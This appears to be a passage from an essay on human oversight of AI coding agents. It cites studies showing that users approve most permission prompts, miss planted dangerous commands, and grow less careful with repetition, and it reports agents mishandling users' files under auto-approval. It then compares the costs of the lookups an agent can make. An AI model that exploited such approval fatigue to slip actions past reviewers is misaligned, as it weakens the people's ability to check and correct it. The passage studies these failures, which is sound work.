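Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

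*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in real work. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. Reviewers may also have learned that the agents' code was usually good, so fatigue may not explain all of the increase.

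Some users turn off approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. Some users said they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, a prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

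The break-even probability of a mistake is higher when users pay little attention to prompts. If a prompt catches only 13.6% of mistakes, a mistake must be about seven times as likely to justify the prompt as to justify a perfect check that takes the same effort. If the prompt catches 5%, a mistake must be 20 times as likely. An unnecessary prompt may also make the user less likely to catch the next mistake.

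People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks about something larger than a single command. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People also can't answer a question such as "Do you mean Dana Ortiz or Dana Wu?" by clicking "approve", though none of these studies measured how carefully they answer such questions.

### Four kinds of lookup compared

The table combines measurements with rough estimates. Dollar costs are calculated at an assumed $10 per million generated tokens and $60 per hour of the user's time. The web search returns 2,000 tokens, which the model reads once, and the user takes 30 seconds to answer a question.

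| Lookup | Time | Money | False alarms | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local program check | 2.55 ms, or up to about 3 seconds the first time (measured) | Almost nothing (estimate) | None for whether a program exists, 7–10% when it also checks options (measured) | Whether a program or option exists on this machine |
| Registry query | Under a second (estimate) | Almost nothing (estimate) | Rare if the agent asks the right registry (estimate) | Whether the name is registered, and often who published it and when |
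| Web search | A few seconds (estimate) | About 1 cent (estimate) | Unknown, and misleading support for a wrong name may be the bigger risk | Which of several real things best fits a description |
| Question to the user | Half a minute, or hours if the user is away (estimate) | About 50 cents (estimate) | Few if the question is clear (estimate) | Which thing the user meant, but not reliably whether it exists |

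On these assumptions, asking the user one question costs as much as 50 searches, so an agent should usually search first if a search could answer the question. The difference is smaller in a long task, because the harness keeps sending the search results back to the model, and larger if the question makes the user less attentive to the next one.
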